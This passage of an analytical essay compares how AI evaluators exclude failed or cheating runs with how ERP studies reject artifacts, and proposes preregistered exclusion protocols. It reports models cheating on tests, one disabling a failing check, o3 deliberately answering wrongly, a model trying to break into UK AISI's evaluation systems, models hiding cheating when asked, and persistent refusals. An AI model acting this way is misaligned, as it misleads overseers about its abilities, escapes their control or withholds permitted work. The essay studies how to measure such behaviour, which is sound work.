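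The estimates are so far apart because they depend on how the evaluator counts attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length and cheats on five. Of the other five, it solves three and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 60% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If cheating is common on many of the longer tasks, the choice of rule can change the estimated horizon a lot.

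If nobody knows how the cheating attempts would otherwise have ended, the first and last rules in this example also give the lowest and highest that the model's honest success rate could be. METR's lowest and highest figures are roughly the same kind of limits, and they are so far apart that we can learn little from the test about the model's ability on long tasks.

Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the rest, which is doubtful. A model may cheat mainly when it is stuck, in which case it would have failed most of the excluded attempts and 71 hours is too high. But a model may also cheat because it is quicker, even when it could have solved the task. In that case, counting every cheating attempt as a failure makes the model look less capable than it is.

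Exclusion also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and weighting the remaining attempts cannot make up for that. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work, although the test's tasks take a day or less. The interval overlaps with the one for the standard method, so the two estimates do not clearly conflict.

An important advantage of METR's main rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, is that it existed before the test. METR followed this standard method for its first figure instead of choosing whichever of the three figures looked most plausible. But the rule depends on detecting the cheating. Any cheating attempt that METR's checks missed would have counted as a success, and any honest attempt they wrongly flagged would have counted as a failure. METR's published summary doesn't include the number of flagged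 attempts, so readers can't work out how sensitive the result is to such mistakes.

For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, though, counting cheating as failure produces the most reassuring of the three figures. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared, not on that figure. The judgment may well be correct, but part of the evidence for it came from the developer.

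The cheating attempts are among METR's most useful transcripts for evaluating behaviour. Deleting them from the whole study would have hidden one of its main findings, that the model cheats unusually often. METR avoided this by reporting the cheating separately from the capability estimate.

### Corrections and exclusions in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card or model card, a long document of test results, with each major model. Some later versions of the card include a list of changes, which can show how the developer handled problems it found after publication.

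Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally reported a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. In March, 17 days after publishing the card, Anthropic reported that an improved check for cheating had found nine more questions that the model had answered in an unintended way. Anthropic marked these answers as incorrect, which lowered the score to 74.01%. A similar correction lowered the score for several agents working together from 82.62% to 82.07%.

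Anthropic made these decisions post hoc, but they went against its own interest, and the document dates them and gives the reason. Anthropic could have excluded the nine questions instead of counting them as failures. The size of the change implies that the test has about 1,270 questions, so excluding nine successes would have given a score of about 74.5%, half a percentage point higher than counting them as failures. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so its scores for other setups may still include some unintended solutions.

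In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected an earlier card, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, by replacing incorrect results for a test called "Claude Code Impossible Tasks". It had published the correct results a month before, in an addendum for its next model. Anthropic doesn't describe the change as an exclusion.

BrowseComp and SWE-bench Verified measure capability, but system cards also report rare behaviours, and missing transcripts matter more for those. Transformer reports, for example, that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol work through real coding tasks from its employees, and in about 0.25% of them the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

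If OpenAI had been unable to grade 1% of those transcripts, the worst-case rate would be about 1.25%, five times the reported figure. A developer that reports exclusions only for its capability tests therefore omits them from evaluations like this one, where readers need them most.

None of these cases shows evidence of deliberate concealment. OpenAI named its 23 missing tasks, Kirgis and colleagues listed all 25 of theirs, METR published the result under each rule, and Anthropic dated its corrections. But these cases became public because the evaluators disclosed them, so they can't show how often other evaluators hide exclusions, which would leave a score that looks complete.

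Outside testers don't entirely solve this problem. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't lead it to change any conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

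## Can a rule tell a broken run from a bad result?

ERP researchers can reject blinks by rule because a blink and a brain response have different sources. A researcher can usually recognise a blink without knowing how the brain responded on that trial.

When an AI agent refuses a task or cheats, the behaviour comes from the system under test. The agent may also have caused a crash. An evaluator who discards such transcripts as artifacts may therefore discard the behaviour the evaluation was meant to measure. A sensible exclusion rule has to depend on the cause of the failure, which is often hard to establish.

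### Sorting failures by cause

| Cause | Example | Reasonable treatment in a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The connection to the model drops | Run the attempt again and report the failure separately |
| Grader | The grading model's reply contains no grade | Grade the same transcript again |
| Task | The answer key contradicts the instructions | Repair the task, or remove it for every model |
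| Model | The agent gives a wrong or unreadable answer | Keep the attempt and count it as a failure |

UK AISI's Inspect software follows this logic when it marks a model's unreadable answer as wrong but leaves a grader's unreadable verdict unscored. UK AISI also provides codes for recording the reason, such as a refusal, an empty reply or a failed grader, so a reader can tell refusals from wrong answers even though both count as zero. However, when Inspect averages several attempts at a task, the codes may remain only in the records of the individual attempts.

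Evaluators should also check why an attempt failed before they rerun it. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering, allows retries only for infrastructure failures. If evaluators also retried wrong answers, an agent that solves a task 40% of the time would pass 78% of the time with three tries. The benchmark reports its results with and without retries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that evaluators count infrastructure errors even when they exclude them from the score, because the remaining runs may no longer represent the intended sample.

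How a run ended doesn't always show why it failed. When a run runs out of memory, the computer may be at fault, or the agent may have written a program that needed too much, so *Accelerate Bench* counts it as the agent's failure. *InfraBench* gives agents full control of the systems they repair. If an agent cuts off part of the network, the evaluators grade the damage, because excluding the run would let an agent get a second attempt by breaking the system.

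Timeouts aren't always failures either. In *Benchmarks as Software*, graders checked the state the agent had left when time ran out, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts they graded passed. A rule that excluded all timeouts would remove those successes along with many failures.

Some faults produce no error message. To check an agent's work, a grader often carries out the correct actions in the same simulated environment. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that in records from HAL, a public leaderboard, this process had added the grader's actions to the agent's list. The problem affected 68% of 2,334 records from an airline test. Anyone reading those records could credit or blame an agent for the grader's actions.

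*Accelerate Bench* also had three runs that fit none of the four causes neatly. The agents had to make scientific programs run faster, and Anthropic's automatic safety filters stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks because they flagged cybersecurity or biology content. Normally the agent software would have passed the flagged requests to another Claude model, but the evaluators' setup prevented this. The score depends on how they treat the three runs:

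| Treatment of the three stopped runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as zero | 59.4% |
| Leave out | 65.6% |
| Fill in with Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the same tasks | 65.2% |

The benchmark uses 59.4% in its main table and discloses the other figures. Someone choosing a product might prefer a score that includes the replacement model, since that is what a customer would normally get. Someone studying Opus 5.5's own skill has no result for those three tasks. Someone studying how often safety filters block legitimate work would count the three stopped runs as results.

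### A model that would not try

UK AISI's 6,390 hacking transcripts contain a more serious case. Each of the nine models made ten attempts at each of the 71 tasks. The agent had to find and submit a hidden string of text called a flag. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, ran out of room for more text, or used 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process.

About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which UK AISI calls B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of an apology and a refusal, which it usually entered with the tool for submitting flags. The software treated each refusal as a wrong flag and let the attempt continue, so the long transcripts looked like persistence. B4 used the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 per attempt.

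A rule that discarded empty or very short transcripts would have missed these refusals, which counted only as failures in the pass rate. The researchers found the problem by reading some failed transcripts and then checking transcript lengths and tool use.

The refusals leave much of B4's skill unmeasured. B4 refused in 213 of 710 attempts (30%). If it had succeeded in 100 of the other 497, for example, its pass rate would be 14% with refusals counted as failures and 20% with them left out. If it had also attempted and solved every task it refused, the rate would be 44%. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted.

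It also matters which tasks B4 refused. If the refusals were spread evenly, each task still had about seven genuine attempts, and leaving out the refusals would give a reasonable estimate. If they were concentrated, up to 21 tasks may have had no genuine attempts. There is slight evidence that they were concentrated. The institute plotted one failed attempt at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 had run hardly any commands in seven of those attempts.

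The same transcripts are valid data for a behaviour evaluation. They show that B4 refused in at least 30% of its attempts under these conditions. Because the refusals are the finding, all 710 attempts belong in the denominator. But a developer couldn't use the transcripts to argue that B4 can't hack, because a different prompt, or a user determined to get around the refusals, might bring out the skill. Measuring that skill would require new attempts in which the model actually tries.

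Other models in the study worked for a while and then gave up, writing that the task was impossible, requesting the user's help or telling the user what to do next. The institute calls these soft refusals, but a model that isn't good enough might write the same thing. Dubois and colleagues define an "indirect refusal" to include abandoning a task because it is supposedly unsolvable. This label is useful for finding transcripts to check, but it would be dangerous as an exclusion rule because an agent's score would rise whenever it gave up on a task that was too hard for it. Unless there is other evidence that the agent was unwilling, these attempts should count as failures in the score.

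### When the model says it is being tested

A model may write that its task looks like a test. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching for words such as "scenario" and "roleplay", or for mentions of safety testing. Their example scanner records whether the model seems aware of being tested (yes, no or unsure) and whether the remark appears only in its private reasoning. Sometimes the test itself contains a clue. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later.

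These runs are a concern because a model that detects that it is being watched may behave better than usual. Suppose a model mentions a test in 300 of 1,000 runs, and does something harmful in 3 of those 300 and in 35 of the other 700. The overall rate of harmful behavior is 3.8%, and excluding the 300 raises it to 5%.

The 5% may be closer to how the model behaves in ordinary use, but the exclusion doesn't establish this. A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so some of the remaining 700 attempts may be unusually well behaved too. The two groups of attempts may also involve different tasks, since an artificial-looking task might be easier to recognise as a test and offer fewer chances to do harm. Evaluators should therefore keep all the attempts and report the two rates separately, preferably for the same tasks.

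A model that notices it is taking a capability test may deliberately do worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly. A deliberately wrong answer is poor evidence of what the model knows about physics, but it is an important safety finding. An automatic check for crashes and formatting errors would treat it as an ordinary wrong answer.

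### The nearest thing to a voltage limit

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so evaluators use scanners, which are programs or language models that label transcripts for features such as refusal or cheating. A scanner with a numerical cutoff is the closest equivalent to a voltage limit in ERP research.

Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search missed refusals that used different wording, so they replaced it with a language model that assigned each full transcript one of four labels, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples and reported an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether a transcript contained a refusal.

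F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the feature, and recall is the share of transcripts with the feature that the scanner flags. If TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrong flags and FN the number of missed cases, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect scanner scores 1. If Dubois and colleagues used this standard formula, a score of 0.998 on 400 samples means the scanner made exactly one mistake. At least 200 of the samples must also have been refusals, because with fewer, one mistake would have lowered the score further.

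This is an excellent result, but it may not carry over to other transcripts. One researcher supplied the labels. The team also refined its definition of an indirect refusal after looking at the validation results, so the final definition needed testing on new transcripts. The write-up names GPT-5 as the scanner being validated but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it.

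F1 also depends on how common the feature is. Consider a scanner that catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of other transcripts:

| Transcripts scanned | Real cases | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 190 | 1 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 19 | 50 | 1 | 0.43 |

The scanner is equally good in both rows, but when real cases are rare, most of its flags are wrong. Evaluators who plan to exclude flagged transcripts automatically should therefore measure precision on a sample where the behaviour is about as common as in the full evaluation.

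Cheating is usually harder to recognise than refusal. Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define it in *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025) as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works. To find it, CAISI has three language models review each transcript and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that each kind of cheating occurred. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* reports the cases with an average rating of at least 5.

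Under this rule, ratings of 10, 4 and 1 produce a flag, while ratings of 5, 5 and 4 do not, and neither result is obviously right. Unlike a microvolt, which means the same thing in every laboratory, a confidence rating of 5 has no fixed relation to the probability of cheating and may mean something different for each reviewing model. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise revalidating a scanner whenever the model behind it changes. CAISI also had people check every successful case of cheating that it reported, though it acknowledges that the scanner may have missed others.

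### What a scanner's mistakes do to the score

| What the scanner looks for | What the evaluator does with flagged transcripts | Effect of a wrong flag | Effect of a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Leaves them out of a capability score | Removes a genuine attempt, raising the score if it was a failure | Counts unwillingness as inability, lowering the score |
| Cheating | Counts them as failures in a capability score | Lowers the score if the attempt was an honest pass | Raises the score if the cheating succeeded |
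| Harmful behaviour | Counts them in a safety test | Raises the measured rate of harm | Lowers the measured rate of harm |

On a test of dangerous skills, a model looks less dangerous than it is when scanners miss refusals or wrongly flag runs as cheating. An evaluator can't fix this by making every scanner stricter, because that would catch more refusals but also wrongly flag more runs as cheating.

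Evaluators also have to decide what to do with correctly flagged attempts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators may discard these attempts when cheating is rare and count them as failures when it is common. In CAISI's own records, successful cheating ranged from 0.1% of transcripts for one method on a coding test to 4.8% on a private hacking test, and both figures are lower bounds.

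Suppose a model passes 500 of 1,000 attempts. If three of the passes came from cheating, its score is 49.7% when they count as failures and 49.8% when the evaluator discards them. If 48 came from cheating, the scores are 45.2% and 47.5%. So the choice matters little when cheating is rare, as CAISI's advice implies. But the evaluator learns how common cheating is only from the results, and should set a threshold for "rare" before looking at them. Otherwise, a model that cheats slightly too often to qualify could still have those passes discarded and receive the higher score.

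### Why advance rules are not enough

Evaluators can't write every exclusion rule in advance, even though doing so would keep them from being accused of choosing exclusions to suit the result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents find solutions that surprise a test's designers, and have more ways to do so as tasks get longer and agents more capable. Somebody therefore has to read the logs afterwards.

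CAISI's cases support allowing later corrections. On one hacking task, a model was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular weakness, but it flooded the server with endless random data instead, and the grader accepted this. On a coding task, a model disabled a failing check. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left the answer to one hacking challenge in a file that agents could read. A strict ban on later corrections would have forced the evaluators to report these passes as genuine skill.

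ERP researchers have less need to discover new kinds of artifact after setting a rule, because eye and muscle activity doesn't adapt to resemble a brain response. An unexpected artifact can still ruin a study, but a voltage limit will often catch it even if nobody knows its source. In an AI evaluation, a model that takes a shortcut may get a passing grade with a transcript that looks ordinary.

Reading the logs doesn't settle every dispute, however. The two human teams that checked the 50 τ-Bench airline tasks disagreed about nine of them. Deciding whether a task is fair is much less clear-cut than recognising an apology and a refusal, so an evaluator who reads the logs can easily find faults that favour a preferred result.

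Evaluators should be allowed to add new rules, but with restrictions on how they make and apply them. They can write a rule using only a random sample of the transcripts, then apply it unchanged to the rest. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend checking a scanner on transcripts not used to develop it. A small sample may miss rare problems, though. If a fault affects one transcript in 1,000, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing it. Evaluators who find such a fault later can still correct for it, but they should label the correction as post hoc.

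They also need to look for faults in both passes and failures. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts, but faults caused five of the passes and five of the failures. Removing all ten leaves the score at 50%. Removing only the five failures raises it to 52.6%, even though each exclusion is justified.

Whoever applies the exclusion rule should not see the grade. The grade is harder to hide than the condition label on an ERP trial, because the transcript may show that the agent found the flag or that its program failed. CAISI, however, gives its reviewers the grade because they struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. As a compromise, the scanner could first decide without the grade whether the agent broke a rule, and the evaluator could then use the grade to see whether the violation earned a pass.

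Finally, evaluators should report the score with and without the new rule, so that readers who think the rule is unfair can use the original score.

### When the extreme run is the finding

These safeguards work reasonably well for capability scores, but behaviour evaluations are harder, partly because a run that is useless for measuring skill may contain the most important evidence about safety.

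UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a run on a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked no information, but the institute says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

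Any sensible rule for a capability score would exclude this run, because the task was impossible. But deleting the transcript from the whole study would have removed the study's most alarming result. An ERP researcher loses almost nothing by discarding a rare extreme trial, but discarding a rare extreme run from a safety test may remove the main finding.

Behaviour evaluations also need to count different events from capability evaluations. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a shortcut misleads a benchmark when the test makes it available, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. If an agent copies leaked answers and gets no credit, its capability score needs no correction, but a behaviour evaluation still needs to count the attempt.

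Most cheating may be unsuccessful. CAISI found many more attempts than successes. Agents often guessed at flags without solving the challenge, and some edited test files that the software restored before grading. Every model in UK AISI's study tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. To the institute's knowledge, no model passed by cheating in its published results without being caught, so an evaluator who recorded only successful cheating would miss nearly all of this cheating.

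Models' own accounts can't reliably replace a scanner. When UK AISI asked models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss it either.

For rare and serious behaviour, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on not missing cases. A low cutoff produces more false alarms, but people can check them. In the earlier example with 20 real cases among 10,000 transcripts, the scanner flagged 69, which a small team could read. CAISI built its scanner similarly, starting with reviewers that flagged too much and then reducing the false alarms.

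Missed cases are much harder to find. UK AISI tested its scanner on examples of cheating that people had already identified, which may not include the subtlest kinds. Evaluators can also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but this gives limited reassurance when the behaviour is rare. If they read 300 and find no cases, the true rate among the unflagged transcripts could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. In an evaluation with 10,000 transcripts, that could mean almost 100 missed cases.

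## What should an evaluator fix in advance, and who can check it?

Under ERP guidelines, researchers should report how they rejected trials and how many they lost, but they don't have to settle the rules before the study. A protocol for model evaluations has to go further and record the date each rule was set.

### A plan for an invented evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often AI agents delete records without permission. In each of 50 tasks, an agent has to tidy a company's customer database. Two models, A and B, attempt every task ten times with a safeguard that asks a person to confirm each deletion, and ten times without it. That makes 500 attempts for each model in each condition, or 2,000 in total. An attempt counts as harmful if the agent issues a command to delete a record that the user told it to keep. The developer will release a model only if fewer than 3% of its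 attempts without the safeguard are harmful.

The plan begins with the grounds for exclusion and their cutoffs. Three are enough here:

1. The attempt never began, meaning that the log contains no output from the model.
2. The connection failed partway through, the evaluator's server records show an outage at that moment, and the agent had not yet issued a harmful command.
3. The grading model failed to give a readable verdict in three calls.

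Everything else stays in the denominator, including refusals, timeouts, crashes the agent caused, and attempts in which the agent wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

The second rule deliberately treats harmful and harmless attempts differently. If the agent has already issued a harmful command when the connection fails, the attempt still counts as harmful. A connection failure can therefore exclude a harmless attempt but not a harmful one, which makes the measured rate of harm slightly too high. In a safety test, overestimating that rate is better than underestimating it.

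In the plan, the evaluator then specifies who applies the rules and what they may see. Software can apply the first and third rules. For the second, a program searches the command log for harmful deletions, and a person compares the time of the failure with the server records. That person doesn't see the model's name, the grade or the transcript, in which the safeguard's requests for confirmation would reveal the condition.

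An attempt that never began gets up to two retries. If the servers fail 10% of the time at random, one attempt in 1,000 will fail three times in a row, or about two in the whole evaluation. A much larger number would suggest that the failures weren't random, perhaps because one task's files crash the software. Attempts that broke off partway get no retry, because a retry would give the agent a second chance at a task it had already started.

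The maximum exclusion rate needs more thought. ERP laboratories often drop a participant after losing 25% to 35% of the trials, but a limit like that would be useless for rare harm. With *r* as the harmful rate among graded attempts and *d* as the share excluded, the worst-case rate over all attempts stays below a threshold *T* only if

*d* < (*T* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

With a threshold of 3% and an expected rate of about 1%, the evaluator can lose at most 2.0% of the attempts, so the plan allows up to 10 exclusions out of 500. Comparing two capability scores is less demanding. If the models' pass rates differ by Δ and each model loses a share *d* of its attempts, the better one is sure to stay ahead only if *d* < Δ/(1 + Δ). With a lead of five percentage points, each model can lose up to about 4.8% of its attempts.

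If exclusions go over the limit, the result is void, and the evaluator may not use it as evidence that the model meets the threshold. The evaluator still has to publish the counts. Otherwise, anyone with a bad result could get rid of it by letting enough attempts fail. The plan also specifies how to rescue a void result. Two people who don't know which model produced the transcripts grade the ones that the grading model could not.

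The last item is a dated record of changes. Each entry gives the old rule, the new rule, the reason for the change, and what the person who made it had already seen. If anyone had seen results before the change, the evaluator publishes the score under both rules.

When the evaluation is over, the evaluator fills in this table:

| Model and condition | Planned attempts | Excluded (never began + cut off + no verdict) | Graded | Harmful | Rate among graded | Limits over all planned attempts |
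|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with safeguard | 500 | 4 (1 + 2 + 1) | 496 | 2 | 0.40% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| A, without safeguard | 500 | 6 (0 + 4 + 2) | 494 | 6 | 1.21% | 1.2% to 2.4% |
| B, with safeguard | 500 | 6 (1 + 3 + 2) | 494 | 3 | 0.61% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| B, without safeguard | 500 | 19 (0 + 5 + 14) | 481 | 5 | 1.04% | 1.0% to 4.8% |

A reader can check that the excluded and graded attempts in each row add up to 500, and can recalculate both worst-case limits.

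Without the safeguard, model B appears slightly safer than model A, but B lost 3.8% of its attempts in that condition, so its result is void. The evaluator can look at the grading model's failures, because the table shows 14 in that condition and only five in the other three rows combined. Suppose two people read those 14 transcripts and find nine harmful ones. B's rate would rise to 14 of 495, or 2.8%, more than twice A's. The limits would be 2.8% and 3.8%, so the evaluator couldn't show that B meets the threshold.

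Model A stays under 3% even if all six of its excluded attempts were harmful. However, these limits don't allow for chance. If A had 12 harmful attempts out of 500, the 95% Wilson interval would reach 4.1%. An evaluator needs more attempts to rule out a 3% rate after allowing for both missing transcripts and chance.

### Parts of the protocol that evaluators already use

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) publish something close to the exclusion counts in this table in *AURA-Eval*. They show a model the log of an unfinished task, which stops where the agent faces a risky decision, and ask for the next thought and action. Three AI judges then vote on whether the action is safe. For each of 20 models, tested on 1,249 items, the researchers report how many responses lacked a thought, an action or both, and how many got no majority verdict.

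Those counts matter most for STAIR-Llama3-8B, a small model that its developers trained to be safer. It gave no action on 112 items, or 9%. Shang and colleagues explain that it typically reasoned at length and then refused, without putting the refusal in the required format. The judges had no action to grade, so those items dropped out of its safety score.

A strict format rule has probably made a cautious model look more dangerous than it is, and the published figures are detailed enough to estimate the effect. The model's unsafe rate was 40.3% among graded actions. If all 112 missing actions were refusals and count as safe, the rate falls to about 36.7%, below the 39.2% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, which lost only 13 actions. The averages also imply that about 90 of the missing actions came from items where the agent had no safe way to do what the user asked. On those items, the same assumption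 would lower the unsafe rate from 67% to about 57%.

SAFE-O1 7B left out its reasoning on a similar number of items (113), but refusals can't explain most of these cases, because 69% of the responses carried out the request. A protocol therefore needs counts by reason as well as by model. The missing reasoning didn't lower SAFE-O1's safety score, because the judges grade safety from the action alone and the researchers use a separate denominator for each measure.

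Disagreement among the judges caused almost no exclusions from the safety score, because three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority unless one fails to answer. An evaluator can prevent some exclusions when designing the test. Wrong verdicts are a bigger concern, and a table of exclusions can't reveal them. In a check that deliberately included hard cases, a panel of five AI judges agreed with people about safety on only 66 of 84 items.

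*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides an example of blinding and of a record of changes. The study covers 2,160 attempts at airline and retail tasks from a newer version of the airline test that Kirgis and colleagues examined. Im excluded no task and chose the denominators by criteria that didn't depend on how an attempt ended. Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 transcripts without seeing the model, the experimental condition, the answer key or any automatic verdict.

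The two annotators followed written guidelines with a change history, which was needed because they changed a criterion after the first round. In that round, they agreed on whether the agent had followed company policy in only 65% of transcripts. They met, narrowed the question to whether the final state of the database complied with the policy, and judged the transcripts again separately. Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at 0.31. Im discloses this and kept the original labels, so readers can see that the new criterion didn't really solve the problem. The blinding is less reassuring than it could be because one annotator had designed the study and the other worked at the same company.

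The study also shows that keeping every task doesn't guarantee a correct score. An estimated 11% of all attempts failed against the benchmark's answer key even though the agent had handled the task correctly by the annotators' standard. A fixed grader can be consistently wrong. When run twice, an AI judge gave the same verdict on 98% of transcripts, yet it passed all 11 in which the annotators found that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database.

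### What the reporting templates ask for

Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting AI evaluations, but these forms barely cover excluded attempts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form in which evaluators describe who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. None of the form's nine headings is about exclusions. Exclusions would fit most naturally under methods, where Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to guidance for each kind of test.

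They scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 under each heading, judging only how thoroughly each report covered the subject. The average score was 0.86. The lowest average, 0.15, was for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, where only three reports scored above 0. Readers will therefore rarely find out whether an evaluator had a reason to favour certain exclusions.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected existing results instead of asking evaluators to fill in another form. Their database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They checked whether each score came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. That minimum is two basic settings and, for tests of agents, details of the software, plan and limits as well.

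| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores missing at least one of these details | 96.5% |
| Details that developers supplied, where an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark | 0.0% |
| Details that the outside evaluators supplied for the same pairs | 16.6% |
| Combinations of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Benchmarks with a link to a preregistered plan | 0.0% |

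These minimum details don't include the number of excluded attempts, so a score could pass the check without it. Even so, few scores would pass in practice. Reports that omit something as basic as the maximum length of a model's answer are unlikely to give a count of exclusions for each reason.

The last row shows that someone who looks up a benchmark in the database won't find a plan to compare with the scores. It doesn't prove that nobody preregisters, because Reuel and colleagues recorded the link once for each benchmark, and a plan usually belongs to one evaluation of particular models.

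*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological skills, which its developers wrote after consulting 23 experts. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), a network of government AI institutes advises evaluators to give readers enough information to understand and use the results responsibly. For a rare harm, that has to include the number of missing transcripts.

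### Registering a plan before the runs

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for preregistering model evaluations. It divides an evaluation into six phases. In the first three, evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a plan, which they submit to a repository that records the date. Then they collect the data, analyse it and publish a final report that explains any departures from the plan.

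An evaluator could complete every step of this protocol and still choose the exclusions after seeing the results. Under its checklist, evaluators define and apply their exclusion criteria in the fifth phase, while they are exploring the data by plotting performance and looking for anomalies. Carro and colleagues do want evaluators to document any changes to the criteria, and a careful team could put the criteria in its original plan. Having evaluators define the criteria in the planning phase would close this gap.

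Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases, but five are reconstructions of earlier studies and the sixth is hypothetical. In one of the reconstructed studies, a team had searched for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements, without publicly registering a plan. The six cases show how to fill in the forms, but they don't test whether registration changes what evaluators report. Carro and colleagues also mention that the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it preregisters evaluations, partly to work faster.

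A registration should give the date on which data collection began, so that readers can check whether the plan came before the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, had a registered plan with inclusion and exclusion criteria, and it lists its deviations from that plan. It states that registration came before the manuscript went online as a preprint, which rules out a plan written after publication but not one written after data collection began.

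An AI evaluator can more easily pretend to have written the plan before seeing any results than an ERP researcher can. An ERP laboratory may need weeks to record its participants, while an AI evaluator can often run a test overnight, write a plan that suits the result, register it and run the test again. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback on the plan discourages this, since a reviewer may ask for changes that the hidden results don't support. A stronger safeguard is to register the plan before the evaluator gets access to the model, or before an outside party hands over the test tasks.

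### Choosing among whole runs, tests and models

An evaluator can follow an exclusion rule and still mislead readers by choosing which evaluation to publish. Suppose model A's true harmful rate without the safeguard is 1.2%, so an average run of 500 attempts contains six harmful ones. The evaluator runs the evaluation five times, excludes nothing and publishes the run with the fewest harmful attempts. That run contains about 3.3 on average, so the reported rate is little more than half the true rate, even though the published table is complete and every number in it is correct.

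Some registries let researchers keep a plan hidden until they choose to reveal it. An evaluator could therefore register five plans with different exclusion rules and later reveal only the one that gave the best score. A registry can prevent this by showing how many plans each evaluator has filed for the same test.

Developers can also leave whole tests out of their reports. Carro and colleagues complain that recent model cards from leading developers don't make clear whether this happened. A protocol that covers one evaluation can't fix this. The developer would have to list all planned tests and model versions in advance, then account for each one.

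The best-documented dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model on the leaderboard before release, then withdraw the scores they didn't want. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4. According to Cohere, the study drew on two million of these comparisons between 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Cohere took part in the study and also makes language models, so it had an interest in how the leaderboard treats its competitors.

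The leaderboard's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model the developer releases. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the study's claim that open models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and puts the figure at 40.9%. It says the study left out models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma. It also rejects the claim that private testing can raise a score by over 100 points, because the numbers in the study's original chart didn't come from Chatbot Arena. The Decoder reported that the operators were considering some of the recommendations but denied that submitting several versions automatically gives a developer an advantage.

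These corrections affect the size of the effect. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the first reply missed the main problem, which is that a developer can test dozens of versions and release only the one with the highest score. Publishing only the released model's score doesn't prevent this, because readers never see the other versions' scores.

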